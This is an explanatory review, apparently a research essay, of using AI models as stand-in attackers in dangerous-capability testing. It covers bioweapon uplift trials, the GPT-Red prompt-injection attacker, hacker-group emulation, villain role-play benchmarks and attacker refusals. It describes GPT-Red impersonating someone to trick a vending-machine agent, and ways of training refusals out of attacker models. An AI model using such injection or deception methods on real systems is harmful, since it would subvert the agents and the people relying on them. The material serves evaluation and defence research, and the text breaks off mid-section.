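# Using AI models to simulate attackers when testing for dangerous capabilities

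## What does it mean to have a model stand in for an attacker?

AI developers and governments test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer networks or to help someone make a biological weapon. Every such test depends on assumptions about the goals, skill and persistence of the person who would misuse the model. Evaluators can't recruit real attackers, so they use substitutes. For decades these were hired people or mathematical models. Increasingly they are AI models, which evaluators prompt or train to attack a system, imitate a known hacking group, play a user with bad intentions, estimate the odds of an attack as an expert would, or play the opposing side in a wargame.

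In November 2026 the company Reflection AI was planning to release the weights of its model Beam, which anyone could then download and run, and it had to judge whether Beam would help a novice make a biological weapon. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test that used 20 people as stand-ins for attackers. They had no scientific training and an undergraduate education at most. Each had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with a chatbot as the only source of help. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open model. Nobody did any laboratory work, and an expert marked the plans against 14 elements that a working protocol would need.

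Nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, and so did eight of the ten Kimi users. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi group 6.6, but one Kimi user who scored 56 produced about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. This seems right for the typical participant, even though no group worked without AI, because someone who scores zero with a chatbot has gained nothing that the marking can detect. The conclusion is less certain for the participant who scored 56, since without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of that score came from the chatbot. That uncertainty matters because a risk assessor has to care about the rare person who gets far.

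As far as anyone knows, these 20 people had no wish to hurt anybody. Reflection AI chose their goal, and they stopped after five hours because the exercise ended.

### The vocabulary

Most of what that exercise left out falls under *attacker cognition*: how an attacker chooses goals and targets, plans, judges risk, adapts to setbacks and decides whether to go on. There is some evidence that these ways of thinking shape an attack. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (Kim, Carney and colleagues, 2025) analysed 33 security professionals who filled in psychological questionnaires and then spent two eight-hour days attacking a simulated company network. More reflective thinkers scanned less and moved between machines more once inside. People more willing to take risks made more attempts to gain entry and collect data. Level of expertise did not significantly predict the tactics people used.

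However, the counts varied 3.6 times as much as the statistical model assumes. Such extra variation normally makes results look firmer than they are, although Kim and colleagues write that it makes their tests more conservative. After a rough standard correction, the overall effect of reflective thinking is still strong, but the effect of risk appetite is indistinguishable from chance.

A *threat model* describes who might attack, with what aims, resources and access, and by what route. Reflection AI's threat model involved a novice, a chatbot and a virus that scientists had already reconstructed.

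*Capability elicitation* is the attempt to get a model to perform as well as it can. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual methods, including better prompts, access to tools such as a command line, and setups in which several copies of a model criticise one another. According to the institute, such methods can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. An *elicitation gap* is the difference between the capability a test reveals and what a determined user could get from the model. Because refusals can hide a capability, evaluators often test a *helpful-only model*, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests.

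*Red teaming* is a structured effort to find flaws in a system by attacking it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes manual red teaming, in which people write the attacks, from *automated red teaming*, in which a model or a set of templates generates them. Developers also mix the two, for instance by having a model generate more attacks from a small set of human examples. The usual score is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts or scenarios in which an attack meets its stated goal.

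*Uplift* is how much access to an AI model improves a person's performance. Measuring it properly requires a comparison group without the model and a task, which is usually a substitute for what an attacker would do. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) had volunteers make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, a harmless exercise that served as a "reasonable proxy" for procedures a malicious actor might want.

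All of this evidence can become part of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The safety case may include an *inability argument* that the model cannot give enough help to cause the harm. It may also include a *safeguards argument* that protections will stop or slow attackers enough.

### Five roles

| Role of the model | What goes in | What comes out | Claim the output supports |
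|---|---|---|---|
| Attack generator | A target, a threat model, a definition of success | Attacks and an attack success rate | Safeguards hold, or fail, under strong attack |
| Imitation of a named attacker | A public profile of a group | A series of actions in a test network | A defence would detect or stop that group |
| Simulated user | A persona and a hidden goal | One side of a conversation | A model behaves safely with people like that |
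| Simulated expert | A question, evidence, an expert persona | A probability with reasons | An attack is this likely, or this costly |
| Wargame player | A scenario, a side, its aims | Moves | An opponent would respond in this way |

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) is an example of an attack generator. The company trained a model to produce prompt injections, which are instructions planted in an email, web page or file to hijack an AI system that reads it. For each training scenario, a threat model specifies what GPT‑Red controls and what counts as success. GPT‑Red sends an attack, observes the reply and tries again. It earns a reward when an attack works. The defending models train at the same time and earn rewards for resisting attacks and finishing their original task. GPT‑Red's reward does not depend on whether it resembles a human attacker.

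When a model imitates a named group of attackers, the goal is to resemble that group. Security firms call this practice adversary emulation, which *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) defines as replicating a particular group's documented tactics to see whether an organisation's defences catch them. The documentation usually comes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) turned the catalogue's pages on five state-linked groups into *persona prompts*, which instruct a model to act as a described person or group. They then had the model attack two practice networks. To measure *emulation fidelity*, or how closely the simulated behaviour matched the documented behaviour, they calculated the share of observed techniques that also appeared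 in the assigned group's profile. In the runs where the attacker took over the network, the share was 55 to 80%.

That score is less impressive than it sounds, because the same profile was used to write the prompt and to score the results. A high share shows that the model followed its instructions, but not that those instructions match how the group really behaves, since a public profile contains only what defenders noticed and chose to publish. Several of the researchers also work for the company that makes the attacking system.

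A *simulated user* plays the human side of a conversation. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), the simulator, Claude Sonnet 5, receives a persona, a hidden adversarial goal and instructions on what to probe. It adapts each message to the tested model's last reply, and the tested model never sees the private instructions. The researchers picked this simulator after five of their own experts rated the realism of simulated behaviour on a ten-point scale, which is a modest standard. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) uses a harder one, with 30 tests drawn from 15 published studies of real people.

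The simulated expert doesn't attack anything. It replaces the person who would estimate what attackers can do. The model for this is the *Delphi panel*, in which experts estimate a quantity, see each other's reasons without names attached, and estimate again. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, write the estimate of panelist $j$ in round $r$ as

$$\hat{q}_j^{(r)} = \mathcal{M}\left(Q, E, \pi_j, F^{(r-1)}\right),$$

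where $\mathcal{M}$ is the language model, $Q$ the quantity, $E$ the evidence, $\pi_j$ the panelist's persona and $F^{(r-1)}$ a summary of the previous round. A human panel takes three to four months for three rounds, which explains much of the appeal. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, adds that few people know both a risk domain and AI development. It also lists the known troubles: a bias towards well-documented contexts, disagreement between models, and the difficulty of checking an answer when no true value is available. As Lorenz and Fritz put it, "We cannot run controlled experiments on real adversaries."

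The estimates are inputs to risk models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a misuse scenario into factors such as attempts per actor per year, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage from a success. It then combines the experts' uncertain estimates by repeated random sampling. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) computes "volume uplift" as the number of actors times the attempts per actor with AI, divided by the same product without AI. Attackers decide whether and how often to try, so testing a model's skill cannot measure the number of actors or attempts.

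The wargame player is the role furthest from computer security. Analysts give a model a crisis, a country or armed group to represent, and a set of aims. The model then responds to the other side's moves turn by turn. Analysts read the resulting course of events as evidence of how a human opponent might escalate, bargain or back down.

### What attackers could do and what they would do

Suppose an evaluator could list every plan open to an attacker. Let $S(a)$ be the chance that plan $a$ succeeds and $p(a)$ the chance that an attacker picks it. A test may seek an *upper bound*, the most an attacker could do:

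$$\max_a S(a).$$

Or it may seek a *forecast* of what attackers would do:

$$\sum_a p(a)\,S(a).$$

The upper bound and the forecast can differ greatly. Suppose one plan works 90% of the time, but only one attacker in a hundred would think of it, and the other 99 would follow a plan that works 5% of the time. The upper bound is then 90%, and the forecast is about 6%.

An attack generator searches for high values of $S$ and yields no information about $p$. OpenAI reports that GPT‑Red succeeded in 84% of a set of scenarios where human red-teamers had also attacked GPT‑5.1, while the people succeeded in 13%. GPT‑Red is therefore the better tool for probing the limits of a defence, but its success rate is a bad prediction of what people would achieve in those scenarios. A faithful imitation would predict that better but is less useful for probing limits, because it will be clumsy if the real group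 is, and its failure then reveals little about what a better attacker could do.

The "upper bound" from a search is only the best plan it found, and the true maximum may be higher. OpenAI reports that only one in 2,000 of GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections succeeds against the newer model GPT‑5.6 Sol. But a different attacker might succeed more often, especially since OpenAI used GPT‑Red's attacks to train GPT‑5.6.

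Trials with people can mix the aims of finding an upper bound and making a forecast. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory "to simulate the scenario of a novice actor". About half had AI models with the safety filters off, which suits an upper bound. The choice of participants suits a forecast, because novices may not use all the help available. Of those with AI, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, though the training had covered image tools. That is a useful finding about novices, but a defect in a search for the upper bound, because a determined user would have tried. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not serve as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

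Evaluators need the upper bound for an inability argument and the forecast for an estimate of expected damage. The director of the National Counterproliferation Center drew a similar distinction in May 2006, in testimony quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US policy group. He said that the key questions concern the intents and capabilities of actual adversaries, and that looking at technology alone can lead people to "speculate on nightmare scenarios that are not grounded in reality."

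### Attackers before language models

Hiring people to attack is still the most direct method. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI selects outside red-teamers for their professional background, languages and location, briefs them on the most important risks, and in structured campaigns gives them a threat model. The red-teamers have to think like adversaries, which the paper lists as a possible source of psychological harm. But they are stand-ins too. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025), the project behind the data on the 33 professionals, organisers screened participants with a skills test and told them to infiltrate a small business network and take valuable data. Participants didn't have to choose a victim, fear arrest or wonder whether the attack was worth it, all of which take up much of a real attacker's thinking. A developer who compares an automated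 attacker with hired humans is therefore comparing two substitutes for a real attacker.

Other methods don't need a person to play the attacker. An *attack tree* is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the root. The analyst splits the goal into steps that must all succeed and alternatives where any one is enough, then gives each a cost or a probability. The easiest route through the tree is a rough upper bound, because it covers only the routes the analyst thought of. Adversary emulation software automated some of the attacker's role, but Balassone and colleagues note that the earlier tools ran predefined procedures and didn't adapt to a defender's response.

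*Security games* do build in a response. The defender spreads limited protection over several targets, and the attacker observes this and chooses. A perfectly rational attacker always takes the best option, which real people don't, so researchers weaken the assumption. In the common "quantal response" version the attacker picks target $i$, worth $U_i$, with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\lambda U_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda U_j}}.$$

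At $\lambda = 0$ the choice is random, and it approaches perfect rationality as $\lambda$ grows. *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* (2025) discusses another way to relax the assumption of perfect rationality, "satisficing", in which a person stops searching at the first option that is good enough. Both are attempts to write down $p(a)$ explicitly.

Cognitive models try to derive an attacker's behavior from memory. In *instance-based learning*, a program stores past situations with the choices made in them and decides by retrieving similar ones. A decay setting controls how strongly recent experience dominates, and a noise setting adds human-like inconsistency. *Analysis of Large Language and Instance-Based Learning Models* (Sharma, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) compares such a program and the language model GPT‑4o with 84 students in a ten-minute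 hacking game where half the machines were decoys. The design is good because it compares both kinds of model with people on the same task. The numbers are harder to use because the abstract gives GPT‑4o's worst squared error as 25, while the results section reports an error of 36.

A sharp dispute over how to model attackers arose in 2008, over bioterrorism. The US Department of Homeland Security had built a computer model to rank 28 biological agents by risk. According to the National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, the model used an event tree with 17 stages, from how often terrorists would attack, through their choice of target and agent, to whether anyone detected the attack. At every branch, including the terrorists' decisions, the program drew an outcome at random, using probabilities from experts.

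The National Research Council committee called this a fundamental problem. Natural disasters can reasonably be treated as chance, but a terrorist watches the defences and adjusts. The probability of a terrorist's choice, the committee wrote, "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Suppose two targets each have an expected loss of 100 if attacked and a 50% chance of being chosen. The defender hardens one of them, which cuts its expected loss to 10. A tree with fixed probabilities now puts the overall expected loss at 55, but an attacker who can see the new defences goes to the other target, so the expected loss is still 100.

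The committee proposed three replacements, including a game-theoretic model and one in which attackers respond to visible defensive spending. It advised against basing decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected it. The Department of Homeland Security (2008) responded with a technical review of the committee's draft and attached a literature review of probabilistic methods for "intelligent adversary" problems and a summary of a poll of risk and decision analysts.

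The objection applies with little change to simulated experts. A language model that supplies a fixed probability for an attacker's choice plays the same role in a risk model as the department's experts did. The National Research Council accepted that experts could estimate adversaries' decisions if they considered everything that bears on those decisions, but it called this a daunting task. Part of the difficulty was cost, which language models reduce. An analyst can rerun Lorenz and Fritz's panel every time a defence changes, which few organisations could afford to do with people.

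## Can a model told to act as an attacker behave like one?

Developers usually train language models to be helpful, honest and unwilling to do harm. That training could make a model a bad attacker, either because it refuses the role or because it plays it too nicely. A model asked to play five different attackers may also play all five the same way. Refusals can spoil any test. The other two problems mostly spoil forecasts of what attackers would do, because an attacker unlike any real one can still be useful in a search for the strongest attack.

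### Playing the villain

The most direct evidence on safety training comes from tests in which models play fictional characters. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Moral RolePlay, a benchmark built from scenes in existing stories. It sorts characters into four levels: moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists who put their own interests first, and villains who set out to do harm. Villains made up only 2.6% of the full collection, so the researchers drew a balanced test set of 800 characters, 200 from each level. Each model was given a character profile and a scene, told to perform as an expert actor, and asked to continue the story.

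Other language models marked the results. They looked for places where a character's words, thoughts or actions contradicted the profile, and gave each lapse a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T,$$

where $D$ is the sum of the severities, $D_m$ is the worst single one and $T$ is the number of turns the character spoke. The last term compensates for the fact that a longer dialogue has more room for mistakes.

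Averaged over all the models, scores were 3.21 for playing paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop comes between flawed and selfish characters, with little more between selfish and malicious ones. This is a problem for simulating attackers, because a person who steals data for money is much closer to the egoist than to the storybook villain. Rewording the prompt made no real difference, and neither did letting the model reason first. Among seven models that can run with or without reasoning, the average villain score went from 2.59 to 2.57 with reasoning.

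Under the formula, one extra lapse of the mildest kind lowers the score by half a point, so the gap between the average villain and the average paragon is roughly the size of one mild lapse. Four fewer turns of dialogue would lower the score by 0.6 points, which could produce the whole gap without any lapse. Yi and colleagues found a decline in every model, so the effect is probably real, but it isn't huge.

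"Too Good to be Bad" explains models' poor portrayals of villains by saying that they replace scheming with crude aggression. In its example, two calculating rulers from a fantasy novel meet, each with something to hide. GLM-4.6, the best of the 18 models at playing villains, wrote a wary exchange in which both rulers probe for weakness. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and shoving. If simulated attackers did the same, they would be easier to notice and less patient than real ones, and a defence that caught them would look better than it is.

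The numbers support this explanation less clearly than the example does. Deceitful villains drew an average penalty of 3.54 and selfish ones 3.52, both high. But safety training hardly discourages loyalty, and loyal villains drew 3.74, while loyal paragons drew 3.43, about the same as manipulative egoists. Yi and colleagues also argue that the most safety-trained models do worst, and point to the Claude models, which ranked between 10th and 16th. But DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max took the bottom two places, and the ranking includes no measure of how much safety training each model had.

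Comparing the same model before and after training is a better way to test whether training is to blame. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of the open model OLMo 3.1 from before and after preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and pushes it towards the one people prefer. Before this step, its portrayals of immoral characters scored 2.44 points lower than those of moral ones on fidelity to their profiles, a difference that chance could explain. Afterwards, the gap was 9.66 points. Scores for moral characters barely changed, from 15.88 to 16.67, while scores for immoral ones fell from 13.44 to 7.01.

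This evidence comes from only one model family, and preference training affects much more than safety. It is still stronger than any ranking of different companies' models, because the models compared have so much else in common.

In the main part of the study, which covered 211 characters, all five open models tested scored lower on both benchmarks when playing immoral characters. To check whether morality, rather than the particular characters, was responsible, Jun and colleagues rewrote profiles. Making a moral character immoral cut the score by up to 22 points on one benchmark, but the reverse change raised it by at most 3.5. This asymmetry suggests that rewriting a profile in itself lowers the score somewhat. A more careful test changed only one part of the profile, such as the character's goals, and reproduced about half of the effect.

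Models could still play an immoral character as extraverted or disagreeable, but they did worst on the character's goals and morals. This is a problem for simulating attackers because an attacker's goals matter more than whether they are extraverted. Those goals determine which target they pick and how long they keep trying.

Both studies relied on models as judges, and a judge trained to favour pleasant behaviour might give nasty behaviour lower scores. Jun and colleagues have good evidence against this. Human evaluators showed the same trend. The researchers also tried a method of generating text that brings out the immoral parts of a profile, and the judge's fidelity score for immoral characters played by the small model Qwen3-8B rose from 6.39 to 14.38, when a judge biased against nastiness should have lowered it. They concede that the difficulty of writing conflict and manipulation may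 partly explain the remaining gap. Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026, which might be better or worse at this kind of role-play.

These findings probably apply less to planning an attack than the studies' titles suggest. Raters in these studies judge whether a character stays in character, but the success of a break-in doesn't depend on how cruel the intruder sounds. A model trained to succeed at attacks can also learn to deceive. OpenAI started GPT‑Red from GPT‑5.5, its best model at the time, and GPT‑Red later posed as someone else to trick an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office into cutting a price to 50 cents.

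So safety training doesn't remove the ability to plan something dishonest. But the role-play results are a reason for caution when using a prompted model to estimate $p(a)$, the chance that an attacker picks a given plan. If the model has trouble keeping to a selfish character's goals, then the targets it chooses, the risks it takes and the point at which it stops are weak evidence of what a selfish person would do.

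### Models that refuse the part

Some models refuse to act as attackers. In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) found that GPT‑4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. GPT‑4 is old, but the problem persists. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who co-wrote a paper on an automated red-teaming agent from the security firm Dreadnode, told Help Net Security that the agent sometimes refuses legitimate work because its underlying model treats the operator's goal as harmful. The article, *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, says this happens with self-harm and weapons of mass destruction, which are categories where evaluators badly need the tests.

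When a model playing the attacker refuses to write an attack, the target faces none, and the round can be wrongly counted as a successful defense. Owiredu-Ashley tried to eliminate refusals by training a version of Llama 3.1 70B on 10,724 examples, then used it to attack three models in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds each. The trained attacker still refused three times, all in its five conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those conversations ran to 41 rounds in total, so refusals affected about 7% of them. The paper describes the refusals as three of Gemini's ten possible turns, a share that would have seriously distorted the results.

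The same attacker had a second fault, which Owiredu-Ashley calls drift. Over a long conversation, it gradually abandoned its objective, probably because its training examples were all single messages. Real attackers give up because the attack has become too expensive or frightening, or because they have found an easier victim. An evaluator therefore learns very little from drift about when a person would give up.

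Error messages can also be mistaken for refusals. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four older models 100 times each against a deliberately vulnerable server. The instructions described the job as an authorised security test, and if a model refused at the start, the software repeated that statement once. No refusal persisted after that. An earlier draft had reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude Sonnet 4, but Erdem then read the full logs and found that the supposed refusals were error messages from an overloaded service. Anyone who counts refusals automatically could make the same mistake.

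Erdem's experiment had no runs without the authorisation, so it can't show how often these models refuse by default. Its results fit with Dheekonda's experience if refusals depend heavily on the subject. A request about biological weapons looks far less like ordinary professional work than testing a practice server does.

The obvious remedy is to use an attacker model that was never trained to refuse. OpenAI used an internal helpful-only model in its controlled experiments on attacker training. Outside evaluators usually can't get one from a leading developer, so they look for a public model with fewer restrictions. Dreadnode's team used Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as both the attacker and the judge. But evaluators who do this are choosing an attacker because it refuses less. If the most capable models are also the ones that refuse, the test will understate what a determined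 person could do after getting past a strong model's refusals.

The other solution is further training, which doesn't have to start from an unrestricted model. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes turning a safety-trained model into an effective attacker, as OpenAI did with GPT‑5.5. However, the refusals can return. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), the attacker and the defender shared one set of weights, and the Llama version sometimes started refusing to attack, though the Qwen versions never did. The proposed explanation is that the original safety training "leaks" into the attacker's role.

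Companies now sell trained attackers as a service. Reflection AI hired the security company Gray Swan to test its Beam model with an attacker called Shade, which makes up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Gray Swan trained Shade partly on techniques from its Arena, a site where people compete to break AI systems. Reflection AI says the aim is to approximate the "adversarial pressure a skilled real-world attacker could apply". "Pressure" seems the right word, because nothing in this set-up represents a criminal deciding whether Beam is worth attacking. Shade makes its 200 attempts because the test allows 200, and the people it learned from were trying to win a contest.

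Removing refusals may not be enough to make a model portray an attacker faithfully. A helpful-only model will write the attack an evaluator asks for, but its developer has often still trained it on people's preferences. In OLMo's case, preference training as a whole came with a sharp loss of fidelity to immoral characters. A large developer could easily check whether its own helpful-only model has this problem by running the villain benchmarks on it.

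### Five hacker groups, one model

Balassone and colleagues tested whether a model that is willing to play an attacker can play more than one kind. They had a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, play all five state-linked hacker groups. In 20 experiments, each profile attacked a business network of about 20 machines and a military exercise network of about 15, facing two different AI defenders in turn on each. The attacker had about five and a half hours each time. It broke deep into the business network in all ten attempts and failed in all ten on the military one. The group it was imitating made no difference to who won.

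The researchers' fidelity score of 55 to 80% is what statisticians call precision, and it has a natural companion, coverage. If $O$ is the set of observed techniques and $P$ the set in the assigned group's profile, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|O \cap P|}{|O|}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|O \cap P|}{|P|}.$$

The claim of good imitation rests on precision, the share of observed techniques that were in the group's profile. Precision was highest for APT29, which Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. On the business network, 33 of the 41 techniques the researchers saw were in APT29's profile (80%). Precision was lowest for North Korea's Lazarus Group, at 21 of 38 (55%).

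But precision doesn't measure omissions, so an agent that did one thing from the profile and then stopped would score 100%. Results are much worse for coverage, the share of the profile that the agent reproduced. Balassone and colleagues put it at 4 to 34% of the techniques that the practice networks could have elicited. The low end comes from the military network, where the attackers got stuck at the edge. Coverage looks higher in the appendix, which pools all the runs for each group and marks roughly half of a list of about 60 techniques as reproduced for APT29. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, but both show that the agents left out much of the profile.

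Low coverage isn't damning by itself, because a profile collects what a group did over many years, and no real group would use all of it in one afternoon. The similarity between runs under different profiles is more worrying. All 20 runs opened with the same three techniques. In eight of the ten runs on the business network, the agents later made the same move, which appears in none of the five profiles. The researchers also list four habits of the real groups that the agents didn't show under any profile, including taking care to cover their tracks.

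The problem was clearest with APT29, whose prompt described operations "measured in months and years, not days" and asked for extreme stealth. In one run on the business network, the agent set off routine alarms after two hours. Even a model that played the role perfectly would have struggled to show months of patience in five and a half hours.

Balassone and colleagues draw two conclusions from these data that look contradictory. They write that the imitation is good enough for defenders to mistake the agents for the real groups. They also write that the agents "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles", and that defenders couldn't tell the groups apart because the imitation is "too generic". They reconcile the two by saying that behaviour specific to a group emerges only late in a successful attack, while the early stages look the same for every group.

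That explanation is coherent, but precision can't establish its first half, because the groups' profiles overlap. Suppose an agent with no persona uses 40 techniques, and 25 of them are so common that every group's profile contains them. The agent would score 62% against all five groups, well inside the range the researchers report. All 20 runs used a persona, so there is no baseline. A simple check would be to score each run against the other four profiles as well. If the APT29 runs match the Lazarus profile about as well as they match the APT29 profile, the persona has very little effect on which techniques the agent uses.

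There is some evidence that telling a model to act as an attacker affects its behaviour. In a preliminary test, a separately built attack system in a different practice network reproduced distinctive behaviour for two of the five groups. This is a partial replication at best, because the system's developers also co-wrote the paper.

Seven of the paper's 11 authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the attack framework and one of the two defenders, and another works for the company that supplied the networks. The paper declares no competing interests. A finding that anybody can now pass for a state hacking group is good publicity for a firm that sells attack agents. The paper also calls the firm's small defender "strategically equivalent" to Opus 4.6, although the small defender lost an average of 9.8 machines per run on the business network, compared with 4.6 for Opus. The finding that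 the imitations are generic is easier to believe because it is less flattering to the product.

### Where the sameness comes from

Some of the similarity between the agents comes from the experiment's design. All the agents had the same tools, knew equally little about the network at the start, and worked from the same base instructions, which rank methods of attack by how quick and quiet they are. They were therefore likely to open in similar ways. More importantly, the operator sent every agent the same message, telling it to compromise machines and "complete the range". An agent playing an intelligence service therefore had the same objective as one playing a group that steals cryptocurrency, although much of the difference between real groups is in what they want. A fairer test of personas would let each agent decide what was worth taking.

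The model itself probably contributes as well. In Erdem's 400 runs, which all used the same target and instructions, GPT-4o-mini went for one service first in 82% of its runs and a small Qwen model went for the same one first in 63%, while the other two models usually started elsewhere. By Erdem's count, GPT-4o-mini used 98 distinct strategies in 100 runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used 48. The control software pushed every model from one stage to the next and gave the Qwen model a longer memory than the others, so the exact figures don't deserve much weight. But one model can clearly be much more repetitive than another on the same job.

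These habits are strong enough to identify a model. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services for AI attackers to find, and used the traces the attackers left to work out which of 15 models was attacking. They were right about 90% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. That figure overstates how well behaviour alone identifies a model, because agents often supplied their model's name when a decoy asked for it. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the names became useless, but the text the agents wrote still helped to identify them.

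Those are habits of wording and layout. A model could keep them and still choose its targets as a Russian spy would, so Pasquini and colleagues haven't shown that strategy stays fixed under a persona. Their result does make it less surprising that five profiles on one model looked alike. It also suggests that an evaluator who wants varied attackers might do better with five different models than with five personas, though someone would have to test that directly.

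Variety can also come from training. OpenAI reports that early attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses fixed this, because the attacker had to find each one's weaknesses. In a demonstration with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others. This helps with finding flaws, but GPT‑Red varies its attacks because the targets differ. A forecast needs variety that comes from the attackers, since two people may attack the same target differently because one wants money and the other wants revenge.

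Anyone who wants to know whether personas are working has to measure fidelity and variety separately, since a set of simulated attackers can score well on one and fail on the other. Asadi, Appiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Building Behavioral Testbeds for Security and Privacy*, propose a way to do it. They collected 128 personas from the security literature, some of them attackers, and plan to have three language models play them. Their diversity score for a scenario is

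$$-\sum_{j} p(a_j)\log p(a_j),$$

where $p(a_j)$ is the share of personas that take action $a_j$. If every persona takes the same action, the share is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the action adds nothing to the score. The opening moves that Balassone and colleagues observed would get exactly zero, which is the right answer.

The fidelity score is less convincing. Each persona has a rating from 1 to 5 on traits such as risk tolerance, a language model rates the simulated behaviour on the same traits, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two lists. Cosine similarity compares the proportions within each list, not the size of the ratings, so a persona with a 1 on every trait and an agent that behaves like a 5 on every trait would count as a perfect match. A bland agent with a 3 on every trait would score 0.83 against a persona that alternates between 1 and 5. A generic attacker could therefore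 score well, and that is the failure evaluators most need to catch. Averaging the absolute differences between the two sets of ratings would work better. The project is still in progress, with early output for only three personas, so there is time to change the score.

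## How do automated attackers compare with human ones on the same target?

Several studies avoid the problem of unreliable public profiles by giving people and machines the same target and counting who succeeds. The machines now often win, sometimes by a lot, but the margin depends heavily on what the researchers count. In all of these studies, the organisers picked the goal before either side started.

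### Propose, observe, score, revise

Like GPT‑Red, most automated attackers send an attack, observe the response and try again. A judge, which may be a few lines of code or another language model, scores each response.

A cruder method is to write many attempts independently and hope that one works. OpenAI compared this with revising failed attempts, using a helpful-only model with no special training as an attacker and allowing both methods the same number of queries to the target. Revising broke the target in more cases, and the gap grew with the number of queries. This makes sense because the reply to a failed attempt contains clues about why it failed, which the cruder method ignores.

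An attacker that only runs this loop loses what it learned when the task ends. Self-play training keeps those lessons by updating the attacker's weights after each round, while the defender trains too. In OpenAI's experiments, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new approach, fell when the defender learned to resist it, and then rose again. Later versions of the attacker also did better against nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker was gaining skill rather than just switching tactics. When OpenAI trained the attacker alone, the attacker became good at beating the model it practised on but worse at beating others.

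The training also has to enforce the threat model, so GPT‑Red gets no reward for an attack that changes something a real attacker couldn't reach. Without that rule, it could learn to rely on such attacks, and its success rate would be a very poor measure of what a real attacker could do.

Human attackers had a clear lead over automated ones as recently as 2024. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had human red-teamers try to get protected models to answer harmful requests. They succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had held automated attacks to single-digit success rates. But the humans could use several messages while the automated attacks had only one, so the result doesn't separate the effect of using humans from the effect of using more messages.

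According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, automated attackers of that period also often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. Current attackers adapt to the target's replies and can keep a conversation going, so the 2024 result mostly no longer applies. It may still apply to long conversations, since OpenAI says GPT‑Red has had less training on attacks that take several turns.

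### GPT‑Red against 464 people

The human data in OpenAI's comparison (84% for GPT‑Red, 13% for people) comes from a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by trying to hijack 13 AI models.

The organisers decided most of what an attacker would normally have to work out. They wrote 41 scenarios, each with an innocent task for the AI agent, a harmful action to trigger, and one place where the contestant could insert text. Contestants saw the whole conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to cause. In most scenarios the agent also had to keep the user from noticing. Contestants could try an attack, read the response and improve it before asking for a verdict. They didn't know which model they were attacking, because the site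 replaced the models' names with random labels.

OpenAI built its own copy of the contest, removed the human attacks and had GPT‑Red write new ones against GPT‑5.1. The scenarios and goals were new to GPT‑Red, but it had trained against a range of OpenAI's models. It could also send trial attacks to GPT‑5.1 before committing to a final one.

In its announcement, OpenAI describes the 13% as the share of scenarios in which humans succeeded, but the contest's data don't fit that description. Dziemian and colleagues kept 109 successful human attacks on GPT‑5.1 for their benchmark, with no more than nine from any one scenario, so people must have broken GPT‑5.1 in at least 13 scenarios. That is 32% of the contest's 41 scenarios. The true share is higher because GPT‑5.1 only joined for the second of the two main rounds, so not all 41 were available.

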